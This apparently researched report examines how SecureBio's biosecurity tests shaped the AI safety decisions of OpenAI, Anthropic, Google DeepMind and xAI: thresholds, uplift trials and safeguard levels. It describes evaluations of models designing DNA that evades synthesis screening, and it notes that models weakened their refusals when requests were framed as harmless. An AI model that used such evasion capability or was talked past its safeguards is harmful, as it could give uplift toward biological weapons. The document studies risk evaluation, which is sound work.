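The gap of 6.5 points, or about six of the test's 96 questions, is unlikely to be due to chance, since SecureBio gave a margin of only 0.6 points either way for the earlier score. Refusals can't explain the whole gap either. The checkpoint refused 4.9% of the questions, and answering them all correctly would have raised its score to at most 58.1%.

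SecureBio most likely tested GPT-5.5 again. OpenAI said in April that the released model differed slightly from the checkpoints, and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version and report any differences "as needed". The GPT-5.6 card also includes a GPT-5.5 score on ReproBAIT, the test in which an agent rebuilds biological software. SecureBio hadn't used ReproBAIT in its April assessment, so it must have run some version of GPT-5.5 later.

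A later test doesn't show what caused the higher score. The released model may have been better than the checkpoint, or SecureBio may have changed the grading, the questions or the software around the model. Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on this test. SecureBio reports 68% without it, nearly the same as the best score from any version.

If the released GPT-5.5 really was better, the assessment before release underestimated it. At 53.2%, GPT-5.5 appeared to have fallen behind GPT-5.4, while a score of 59.7% would have put it ahead. The promised retest was supposed to reveal this kind of difference, but the higher score seems to have been published only as a comparison figure in the next model's card. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 by about nine points if the higher score is right, or about 15 if the lower one is.

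### How OpenAI reported the GPT-5.6 assessment

OpenAI's summary of the GPT-5.6 assessment is less favorable to its model than the GPT-5.5 summary. OpenAI reports SecureBio's conclusion that GPT-5.6 could give "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computing experience. SecureBio's summary post calls the uplift only "meaningful", although OpenAI may have taken the stronger wording from SecureBio's longer technical report. OpenAI also describes the success at evading DNA screening without mentioning that the version with learned refusals had refused the task, which would have reassured readers.

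OpenAI's card leaves out some findings that reflect badly on the model. It doesn't mention that some of the model's answers contained hazardous material, or that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts on SecureBio's BioTIER. SecureBio ran BioTIER only after the limited release in June, so the result may have come too late for the card. The hazardous answers came from the helpful-only version, so they are weak evidence of how the released model would respond.

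OpenAI's ReproBAIT comparison is slightly misleading. OpenAI reports 85% for the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 and 82% for GPT-5.5, as an example of "more incremental gains". But SecureBio reports an average of 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same as for GPT-5.5. The three-point difference may come from comparing a model without refusals to one that still had them. The helpful-only score makes the new model look more capable, and so potentially more dangerous, than the ordinary version's score does.

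The two summaries show that a short passage in a system card can overstate or understate an assessment's findings, mostly through what it leaves out and which versions it compares. Together, they don't show a consistent effort to play down SecureBio's findings.

### SecureBio's questions as a test for High

OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.4 as High before SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing" that treatment and applying the biological safeguards it had described for GPT-5. Whatever SecureBio found was therefore unlikely to change the High classification.

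For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published more about how it decides. OpenAI uses four tests as indicators for High and sets an indicative threshold for each:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Best score from a GPT-5.6 model |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | 31% | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 84.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% |

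OpenAI's 31% threshold comes from SecureBio's data, in which a score of 30.8% put a virologist at the 78th percentile. OpenAI rounded the score up to estimate the 80th percentile. A year earlier, METR had complained that OpenAI kept its thresholds secret, so publishing them was an improvement.

GPT-5.6 passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the models as High. It warned that two of the tests, the tacit knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated. That left SecureBio's questions as the only test the models passed that OpenAI didn't suspect of being saturated, which gives the questions more weight than an ordinary citation would. But every recent model passes these questions easily, so they may be saturated for this purpose too.

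GPT-5.6 also included two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI rated both High, which it had never done in any category for the smaller and faster members of a model family. SecureBio's questions contributed evidence for this decision, because Terra and Luna also exceeded the 31% threshold. OpenAI's summary of the outside assessment mentions only Sol, so SecureBio's licensed questions may have had a clearer role in the decision about Terra and Luna than its staff did.

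OpenAI again used SecureBio's questions as one of the four indicators when it updated the versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT on August 6. Both models passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI kept them at High. It reported no new outside assessment by SecureBio.

### What else could an assessment change?

An outside assessment could give OpenAI a reason to treat a model as Critical. None of the three tests OpenAI used as indicators for Critical came from SecureBio, although its work seems well suited to this purpose because World-Class Biology, ABLE and the conversations with specialists all concern what an expert could do. The tests cover the packaging of viral shells used in gene therapy, protein binding, and the design of DNA sequences that attract particular proteins. GPT-5.6 Sol fell below the threshold on all three, coming closest on viral packaging, where it scored 0.529 against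 a threshold of 0.600.

OpenAI considers red-teaming and outside tests alongside these three, but it has published no threshold for either. In August it skipped the viral packaging test because the other two results were below their thresholds, so the third couldn't change the determination under what OpenAI called the "currently applicable majority rule". SecureBio's finding of expert uplift doesn't count toward that majority. The Safety Advisory Group could still consider the finding, but outsiders can't tell how strong it would need to be to outweigh three low scores.

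An assessment could also lead to better safeguards for a High model, and GPT-5.6 is one plausible case. OpenAI writes that it added training data for GPT-5.6 to strengthen the boundaries between refusing and answering "that were weak in previous models". SecureBio had found this kind of weakness in GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI doesn't credit SecureBio, and its own red-teaming and user data could have revealed the same problem.

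The extra data didn't immediately improve results on OpenAI's own test either. Without filters, the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 91.1% of dual-use biological prompts, compared with 92.6% for GPT-5.5. The August version reached 94.5%, still slightly below GPT-5.4.

OpenAI also revised its scenarios for attacks with novel pathogens and used feedback from independent experts. It shared the material with a few trusted outsiders, which led to six new tasks for testing its safeguards. SecureBio could have been one of those outsiders, but OpenAI doesn't name them in its description of this work. OpenAI's threat model also includes helping experts create or modify known biological threats, which goes beyond the definition of High. SecureBio's warnings about experts fit that scenario, but OpenAI says it largely carried the threat model over from GPT-5, so the warnings probably weren't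 its source.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 and delayed the general release, which it planned for the following weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes the limited preview to a request from the US government. Nothing suggests that SecureBio caused the delay. The preview card already contained SecureBio's results, and OpenAI repeated the passage without substantive change in the full card on July 9.

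SecureBio doesn't claim to have changed the release. It wrote only that it expected its analysis to help OpenAI continue to deploy models that reduce the risk of biological misuse. No published account appears to credit either assessment with a delay, an added safeguard or a changed setting, though SecureBio's private advice may have had effects that neither organization has described.

### Astra and later models

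OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, much stronger protections, mainly because the model's cybersecurity abilities had led OpenAI to rate it Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about safety, none of which mentions a biological assessment. The measures it describes for internal development include encrypted checkpoints, stricter isolation, and monitoring of the model's actions.

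OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, including attacks on its biological safeguards, and to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. These measures address the kind of weakness SecureBio had found in GPT-5.5, which sometimes became less strict about refusing when a request was framed as harmless. OpenAI attributes the measures to its own training methods and to internal and external jailbreak testing, without connecting them to SecureBio.

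SecureBio doesn't appear to have published an assessment of GPT-6 Astra, but it tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before release. It reported a refusal problem in that model. The problem wouldn't affect whether OpenAI treats the model as High, but it would give OpenAI a specific fault to fix before release.

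## What part did SecureBio's tests play in Anthropic's decisions?

SecureBio's tests contributed evidence to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, but Anthropic would very probably have made the same decision without them. It had already planned stronger protections for its next top model, and its own uplift trial and outside red-teamers gave it other reasons for concern. SecureBio's most influential test was a set of long virology tasks that it developed with other contractors. The VCT is much better known but had little effect, because earlier Claude models had already outscored the experts on it.

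Anthropic still reported results from three of SecureBio's tests for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. These tests mostly concerned whether Anthropic should protect its models as if they could help novices with known weapons, a question it had settled by then.

### Four tests, all run by Anthropic

Anthropic's system cards from 2025 credit SecureBio with all or part of four tests:

- the VCT, in its all-or-nothing format
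- long-form virology tasks, in which Claude works as an agent through the acquisition of a dangerous virus, designing both the overall workflow and the laboratory protocols
- DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion, in which Claude designs DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and also get past DNA suppliers' checks, for 10 different pathogens
- "creative biology" questions, which ask about the unusual knowledge someone would need to engineer harmless organisms

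SecureBio built the long-form tasks with the consultancy Deloitte and, by May 2025, with Signature Science, the contractor that also tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. Anthropic doesn't specify who wrote which parts, so the tasks' influence can't be attributed to SecureBio alone. The DNA screening test appears to be related to the Screening Evasion task in ABC-Bench.

Anthropic ran all four tests itself. Its cards describe outside work by Deloitte, individual specialists and the US and British government institutes, but no assessment by SecureBio's staff like the one OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT agent. Anthropic received the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, which shares the test among developers, so SecureBio may not have known when Anthropic used it.

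Because Anthropic runs the tests, it chooses the prompts, tools and model versions. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran the automated tests on several versions, including helpful-only ones, and reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but it means Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with those SecureBio obtains for other companies' models.

### The warning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

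Anthropic used two of SecureBio's tests as part of its evidence on whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, needed ASL-3. One was a long-form virology task with 13 subtasks. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would count as evidence that the model didn't need ASL-3, and a score above 80% as evidence that it did. Claude scored 69.7%, and Anthropic concluded that the test alone could not settle the question.

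The other was the VCT. Anthropic's threshold required a model to perform consistently at expert level in every subfield of virology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both passed the human baseline, but Anthropic didn't state whether either model met this stricter threshold.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ordinary ASL-2 protections. In its uplift trial, plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.1 times as high when people used the model as when they had only the internet. Anthropic considered anything up to 2.8 times acceptable. Every plan, including one by an Anthropic employee that scored 91%, also contained at least one mistake that would have made it fail. Deloitte's red-teamers found that the model was sometimes more accurate than its predecessor but still made critical errors.

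However, Anthropic thought there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided soon after the launch to apply the stronger protections to its next top model even if it hadn't established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready in advance and to start finding and fixing their faults.

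Anthropic made this plan partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved on "biological weaponization proxy tasks". Anthropic doesn't name the tasks, but the long-form virology task is a likely candidate. SecureBio's work may therefore have influenced ASL-3 most before Anthropic had final results for Claude Opus 4.

### SecureBio's tests of Claude Opus 4

By May, Anthropic had added a second long-form virology task, the DNA screening test and the creative biology questions. Anthropic reported these results for Claude Opus 4:

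| Test | Threshold | Score | Anthropic's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 50% counts against needing ASL-3; above 80% counts for it | 83% | Increased concern |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | The same | 72% | Increased concern |
| VCT | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the threshold | Saturated, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also passed |
| DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion | A workable design for at least one pathogen that evades several screening methods | Some designs would assemble and some evaded screening, but none did both | Threshold not reached |
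| Creative biology | None | 45% | Weak evidence against a large improvement |

Claude Opus 4 passed the threshold for needing ASL-3 protections on one of the two long-form tasks, but Anthropic didn't treat this as proof that the model needed them. The score was the best of five attempts, so it shows what the model could sometimes do, not how reliably it could do it. Most of the improvement on both tasks came from designing genetic sequences rather than writing laboratory protocols.

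The 83% can't be compared with the 69.7% from February, because Anthropic must have changed the task or the scoring in between. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, scored 55% and 63.5% on the two tasks, slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have scored below 55% in the new tests on the first task, where it had scored 69.7% three months earlier. Readers who compare the two cards directly would underestimate how far Claude Opus 4 was ahead.

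Anthropic had also changed the VCT threshold. It now used the average score of SecureBio's experts, a much lower standard than expert performance in every subfield. Even the older Claude models had passed by this standard.

Anthropic's chart of the DNA screening results gave wrong scores for two criteria. On one of them, Claude 4 models appeared to do worse than their predecessor, and Anthropic suggested that the newer models approached molecular biology differently. In August, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* corrected the scores for both criteria. The corrected scores were still far from showing that the models could reliably meet either one.

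Anthropic used the creative biology questions for a different decision: whether a model was approaching ASL-4, which at the time concerned substantial help for state weapons programs with moderate resources. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 10%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already scored 41%. Anthropic didn't know what score would indicate danger, so it could only check whether each new model did much better than the last. It acknowledged that models could cross an important threshold unnoticed through a series of small gains.

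When Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each creative biology question, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 45% to 81%. Anthropic preferred the lower figure because an attacker wouldn't know which answer was right. This is reasonable when answers are hard to verify, though a skilled attacker might recognize some good ideas among many bad ones.

### What Anthropic relied on in May 2025

Anthropic drew its most direct conclusion from its own uplift trial. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. That was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable, and far below the five times that it thought would add significant risk. All participants made critical errors, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

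That judgment is easy to defend, because each group had only eight to ten people. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been exactly 2.8. Deloitte had also updated its marking scheme since February. Under the new scheme, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, which made the increase to Claude Opus 4 look larger.

Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning the Claude 4 models. They found substantially greater risk from Claude Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, although it still made errors that would have stopped many users. According to Anthropic, some outside red-teamers said Claude Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

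In its activation report, Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking Claude Opus 4 was significantly more dangerous than Sonnet 4: its stronger performance on virus acquisition tasks, its more worrying behavior in red-teaming, and its better use of tools in long tasks. The first almost certainly refers to the long-form virology tasks, and the third probably draws on them too. The report doesn't mention the VCT or the creative biology questions, and it doesn't discuss the uplift trial separately.

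In a press interview reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modeling suggested that someone might be able to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. The article also reports that Claude Opus 4 had done better than earlier models in internal tests at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. These statements seem to describe the uplift trial and Anthropic's wider risk estimates more than any SecureBio score.

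These accounts show no single decisive test. The red-teaming and the long-form tasks both appear in the activation report's brief explanation, but the uplift trial is the only result Anthropic directly linked to its inability to rule out ASL-3. SecureBio therefore contributed to an important part of the evidence, along with Deloitte and Signature Science.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4 didn't get the same protections

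Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under ASL-2. It would have struggled to justify the different safety levels using SecureBio's tests alone. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the long-form tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic had committed to further evaluation. The model also passed the VCT threshold, although it scored slightly lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic correctly described the long-form scores as below its threshold for needing ASL-3. For a precautionary decision, however, the more relevant mark was 50%. A score below that would have given some assurance of safety, but neither score was that low.

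Other evidence must therefore have reassured Anthropic about Claude Sonnet 4. In the uplift trial, participants using the model scored 1.70 times as high as the internet group, well below the limit of 2.8. Deloitte found the model similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly less capable than Opus 4. The trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one, but Anthropic didn't expect further testing to change its decision.

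This comparison suggests that the long-form tasks could raise Anthropic's concern about a model without determining which protections it would get. Anthropic seems to have relied more on human trials and red-teaming when the automated scores were ambiguous.

### Would Anthropic have activated ASL-3 anyway?

Anthropic would almost certainly have applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 even without SecureBio's long-form tasks. Apart from its earlier plan, the company was following a rule that favored protection in cases of doubt. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic had to apply the higher standard if a model reached a threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Without the long-form tasks, Anthropic would have had one less reason for concern, but it would still have needed positive evidence that the model was safe enough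 for ASL-2.

Removing the VCT would have made even less difference, though no other developer's test is as prominent in Anthropic's public explanations of biological risk. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* uses it to show that Claude went from scoring below world-class virologists to comfortably above them within a year. Anthropic made the same point in September 2025, when it explained to skeptics why it worried about biology, but added that a quiz score wasn't enough and turned to its uplift trial.

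SecureBio also contributed to ASL-3 through advice, separately from its tests. Anthropic consulted people from SecureBio, Deloitte and elsewhere on how someone might misuse a model. These experts emphasized that most of the danger lay in repeated help over a long project, not in isolated facts. Anthropic designed its protections accordingly, and describes the consultations as key to meeting one of the requirements of ASL-3. It doesn't say which advice came from SecureBio.

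### How the scores changed in later models

The table shows results for Anthropic's largest models from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview figures come from *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the model's system card.

| Model | Long-form task 1 | Long-form task 2 | VCT | Creative biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 72% | Above 22.1% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 67% | 42.9% | 48% |
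| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.2% | 47.7% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 90% | 48.3% | 60.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 81% | 94% | 57.4% | Not used |

Scores on the first long-form task barely changed over this period, although the models became much more capable in other ways. Scores may have reached a practical ceiling, or the remaining points may depend on details that vary from run to run. Either way, the test now shows little about how new models differ. Claude Opus 4.6 scored just below the 80% threshold, but Anthropic sensibly treated the result as at the threshold and kept the same protections.

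The VCT still showed progress. Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, higher than the scores SecureBio recorded for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the test conditions differed.

### Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5

SecureBio's tests made up an unusually large share of the evidence in Anthropic's biological risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Anthropic considered the model a small upgrade and ran only automated tests, with no uplift trial or expert red-teaming. It used the long-form tasks, the DNA screening test and the creative biology questions, along with LAB-Bench and a set of computational biology tasks from the company Faculty. It left the VCT out of the published results, probably because it had classed the test as saturated.

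These tests helped Anthropic conclude that Claude Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, the threshold at which its policy requires a fuller assessment. Opus 4.1 scored only one point higher on creative biology than Opus 4 did in a rerun, well within the margin of error, and the long-form scores moved in opposite directions. The decision was modest, since ASL-3 stayed in place, but SecureBio's tests had a clearer role in it than in many decisions that were more prominent.

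Anthropic linked SecureBio's tests to a safeguards decision most explicitly in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote that the model had outperformed Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both long-form virology tasks and on parts of the DNA screening test, and that "as a result" ASL-3 was appropriate. On its face, this is a stronger link than any Anthropic drew in May.

But the statement was partly wrong. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% on the first long-form task, lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 89%. It also scored below Claude Opus 4.1. The mistake probably didn't affect the outcome, because Opus 4.5 was at least as capable overall as models that already had ASL-3 protections.

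The harder decision was whether Claude Opus 4.5 needed ASL-4, and for that Anthropic relied mainly on evidence other than SecureBio's tests. In a trial, experts with PhDs wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Claude scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet, just below the 2.0 that Anthropic had set as an important warning sign. Their protocols averaged 5.8 critical failures, and an average as low as 4.5 would have been a warning sign. One outside specialist thought some of Claude's ideas for enhanced biological threats were credible, which hadn't happened with earlier models.

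SecureBio's creative biology questions added little to this. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.4%, and by then SecureBio had a preliminary baseline of 14% from people with biology PhDs who had answered some of the questions. A score almost four times that of trained biologists isn't reassuring by ordinary standards, but Anthropic described it only as a slight increase.

### Fewer tests for Claude Opus 4.6

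For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped tests that had become saturated and could no longer support a conclusion either way, removing Deloitte's weapons questions and LAB-Bench from the ASL-3 list. The three remaining tests were the long-form virology tasks, the VCT and the DNA screening test, all of which SecureBio had created or helped create. Anthropic kept the VCT even though it had described the test as saturated nine months earlier.

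By the time SecureBio was supplying or co-developing all of the reported ASL-3 tests, the results no longer had much effect on Anthropic's decision. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 protections to three successive Opus models and was unlikely to remove them because of these results.

Anthropic also changed the thresholds for the DNA screening test. A model would now cause low concern if it produced workable designs that passed at least one screening method for all 10 pathogens, and high concern if it evaded every method for at least one pathogen. Previously, a model could reach the threshold by evading several methods for a single pathogen. Anthropic reported that no model could "reliably" assemble the DNA and evade screening, whereas earlier cards had said that none could do both. The new wording does not rule out that a model sometimes succeeded.

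Anthropic gave even more weight to tests with people in the ASL-4 decision. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the lower thresholds on all six of Faculty's computational tasks for the first time, so those tasks could no longer help rule out ASL-4. Anthropic ran a new trial in which 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to design novel biological workflows. Those with Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders didn't broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

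More than a dozen experts also red-teamed the model. They found it useful for speeding up research but weak at judging which ideas were worth pursuing. Anthropic used their findings and its own quantitative risk modeling to estimate that the model remained below ASL-4. The creative biology score had risen to 60.3%. Anthropic called this a substantial increase but still treated the questions as a weak signal.

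In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that ASL-3 was the right level for the model, but he thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not reliably reach the right answer for the next major release. SecureBio's results illustrate part of the problem, because a model could now pass most of the available tests and Anthropic still would not know how much closer that model was to enabling a novel weapon.

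### Did Anthropic drop the creative biology questions?

Anthropic very probably left the questions out because expert red-teaming had superseded them. *SecureBio*, a page of third-party notes on the Mythos Preview assessment, gives this reason, and it fits the order of the system card, which starts with expert red-teaming, followed by two uplift trials, a section on automated tests for CB-1, and a section on a single automated test for CB-2. The CB-2 test appears to be one from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics that asks models to predict how biological sequences will function.

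Replacing the creative biology questions was a reasonable choice. Anthropic had never found a passing score for them, and even the original Claude 3.7 Sonnet result was far above what SecureBio expected from experts. Red-teamers can also judge new ideas that the writers of a fixed answer key didn't think of. But Anthropic lost a measure it could easily repeat in the same way on every model. The questions were also still informative, since scores rose by 15 points between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

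The other three SecureBio tests remained. Mythos Preview scored above the 80% mark on both long-form tasks. In the DNA screening test, it could assemble sequences or evade screening, but could not reliably do both.

### Do the CB-1 and CB-2 judgments depend on SecureBio?

SecureBio's tests support Anthropic's CB-1 judgments, which concern help for people with basic training, but those judgments no longer depend on the tests. Anthropic now starts by assuming that its leading models need biological safeguards. It released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same ones as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". A high VCT score is consistent with that decision, but a slightly higher or lower score wouldn't change it. The tests could still matter for a smaller model, because a score well below the thresholds might help Anthropic justify lighter safeguards.

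None of SecureBio's remaining tests was in the group for CB-2, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic relied mainly on its red-teaming and two uplift trials to assess Mythos Preview for CB-2. In one trial, people using the model to write virology protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other, on catastrophic biological scenarios, no plan both benefited greatly from the model and had a good chance of success.

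It is less clear how much SecureBio's tests contributed to the assessments of Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic based its assessment of Opus 5 at least partly on a comparison with its earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already publicly available. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* explains that where Mythos had not reached a threshold, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 hadn't either, because it judged the two models to be roughly equally capable. He also noted that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology. If so, a SecureBio-style test might detect an improvement that doesn't change the overall judgment.

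Anthropic has become less confident that its models can't meaningfully help experts with dangerous biological research. WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic described its 2025 models as "well below" the level at which they could give a sophisticated user such help. Anthropic said the evidence was no longer certain for its current models. SecureBio designed World-Class Biology and ABLE with these more advanced users in mind, but neither is among the four tests that Anthropic credited to SecureBio in its 2025 cards.

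## How do Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and other developers use the tests?

Google DeepMind and xAI run SecureBio's tests themselves and publish results, but their model cards don't give a VCT score at which they would have to act. xAI says that its biology results led it to add filters, while Google gave more weight to expert red-teaming. Reflection AI, a newer developer, reports results from more of SecureBio's tests for a single model than Google DeepMind or xAI does. SecureBio says that all the frontier labs have cited its work, which is true of at least four of the five companies it names but uncertain for Meta.

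### Google DeepMind

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) includes results on VMQA, an early version of the VCT, which Google ran internally with one right answer per question. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than the best earlier Gemini model on VMQA and on the other two outside benchmarks, LAB-Bench and WMDP. Google thought the model could make several stages of an attack easier for people with few resources, but concluded that it had not reached the critical capability level.

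*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked that Gemini report, along with the reports on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, against a reporting standard called STREAM. Google gave confidence intervals for its VCT results, which the other two companies left out, but it omitted the human baseline they included, so readers couldn't tell whether Gemini had outscored human virologists. This was a serious omission because in 2025 a VCT result was reassuring or worrying mainly in comparison with the experts' score.

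In August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. It scored higher again on VMQA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached an "alert threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Google uses these thresholds as a warning that a model may be close to a critical level. Google couldn't yet rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level itself, so it added safeguards as a precaution.

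Google says it based the warning mainly on expert red-teaming and the model's general capabilities. Eight internal and seven external experts probed the model on specific attack scenarios and estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google treats multiple-choice tests as weaker evidence because the knowledge they cover is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm.

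VMQA may still have had an indirect effect. Google chose the red-teaming scenarios partly on early signals from its regular evaluations, which included VMQA. But Google doesn't link any scenario to a VMQA result, so the model card shows only that SecureBio's test was part of the evidence.

The safeguards included measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, usage monitoring with human review, and action against abusive accounts. Google also had red teams attack the safeguards. Before the launch, its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed the argument that these measures were sufficient.

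Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well on the VCT as earlier Gemini models and better on LAB-Bench, yet Google concluded that it had not reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that Google had changed how it assessed risk. The old critical level concerned significant help with scientific protocols that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties, while the new one requires uplift that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. After more analysis, Google had also decided that Deep Think had never reached the critical level. Two models with similar VCT scores therefore fell on opposite sides of the alert threshold, though Google kept safeguards for both.

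Google describes its judgment of Gemini 3 Pro as holistic and led by experts. Google considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories. That trial closely matches the Active Site trial, in which novices with AI did no better overall than those with only the internet. Outside testers also red-teamed the model on chemical and biological scenarios. They found that it could save time for people with technical training but gave others little help, and sometimes made things worse. Google doesn't name these testers, so it is unclear whether SecureBio was among them.

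In SecureBio's own testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro later outscored every virologist who had taken the VCT. Even so, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that the critical capability level had not yet been reached. She said the company would not launch a model that was reaching that level without appropriate mitigations, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

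According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 of Google's framework adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but is still below the critical level. Test results could therefore matter earlier.

### xAI

xAI, the developer of Grok, once considered making a VCT score a condition for its safeguards. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February, stated that safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks stayed within set thresholds. For the VCT, the draft had a placeholder, with 15% as an example. It gave 22.1% as the average for expert virologists and 35.4% as the best score from any model at the time.

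A 15% limit would have been very strict, because Grok would have had to score below the average expert and less than half as high as the best models. Since Grok was likely to be a strong model, xAI could probably have met the limit only by making it refuse virology questions or by suppressing its virology knowledge. Either would have made Grok much less useful to legitimate researchers, because the VCT covers standard techniques. The draft also allowed exceptions where the benefits of a release outweighed the risks.

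By August, xAI had dropped the 15% figure. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) still listed the VCT among its benchmarks but set no threshold for it. The new biological and chemical limit required Grok to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions in an internal test that xAI had developed with SecureBio. xAI said it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks.

This limit applies to the answers Grok gives users, whereas the VCT threshold applied to its ability to troubleshoot virology. The change makes sense for a model that runs on xAI's own servers, since Grok can be good at virology and still not give users dangerous information. But outsiders can't check the questions, and xAI gives no score on this test in its cards for Grok 4 or Grok 4.20. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI says only that its input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted chemical and biological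 knowledge.

xAI published the Grok 4 card on the same day as the August framework. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports scores on the VCT's text-only questions with safeguards removed. The version for business customers scored 60% and the consumer version 71%, compared with 22.1% for experts. xAI doesn't explain the gap between the two versions. It called Grok 4's biology capabilities its area of highest concern and wrote that, because of them, it had put narrow filters on biological weapons topics into all its products.

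xAI thus draws a more direct link between capability results and a safeguard than Google does. The VCT can't take all the credit, because Grok 4 also beat experts on BioLP-bench, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. But its lead there was much smaller, at 44% to 47% against 38.4%, so the VCT was probably the more striking result.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) makes a similar link. The model scored 54% on the VCT, and xAI wrote that "in response to these results" it had implemented "initial mitigations" in the form of input filters. The results in question covered several biology and chemistry tests. However, xAI had already reported filters for the same purpose eight months earlier, so Grok 4.20's scores can't have been the original reason for them. They may have led xAI to extend or replace the filters, or xAI may simply have repeated its earlier justification.

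The card also gives Grok 4 a VCT score of 55%, well below both earlier figures. xAI may have switched from the text-only questions to the full test with images, since it no longer mentions a text-only version. Anyone who compared Grok 4.20's 54% with the older card's 71% would wrongly conclude that the new model was much worse at virology.

For Grok 4.6, xAI publicized an analysis by a different outside evaluator, the biology software company LatchBio. xAI's post *Biosecurity at the frontier* (September 2026) presents the analysis and does not name any SecureBio test. One of LatchBio's benchmarks mixes routine biology tasks with 46 tasks that hide a hazard, for example in attached data or mislabeled files. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model in the comparison exceeded 50% on both measures.

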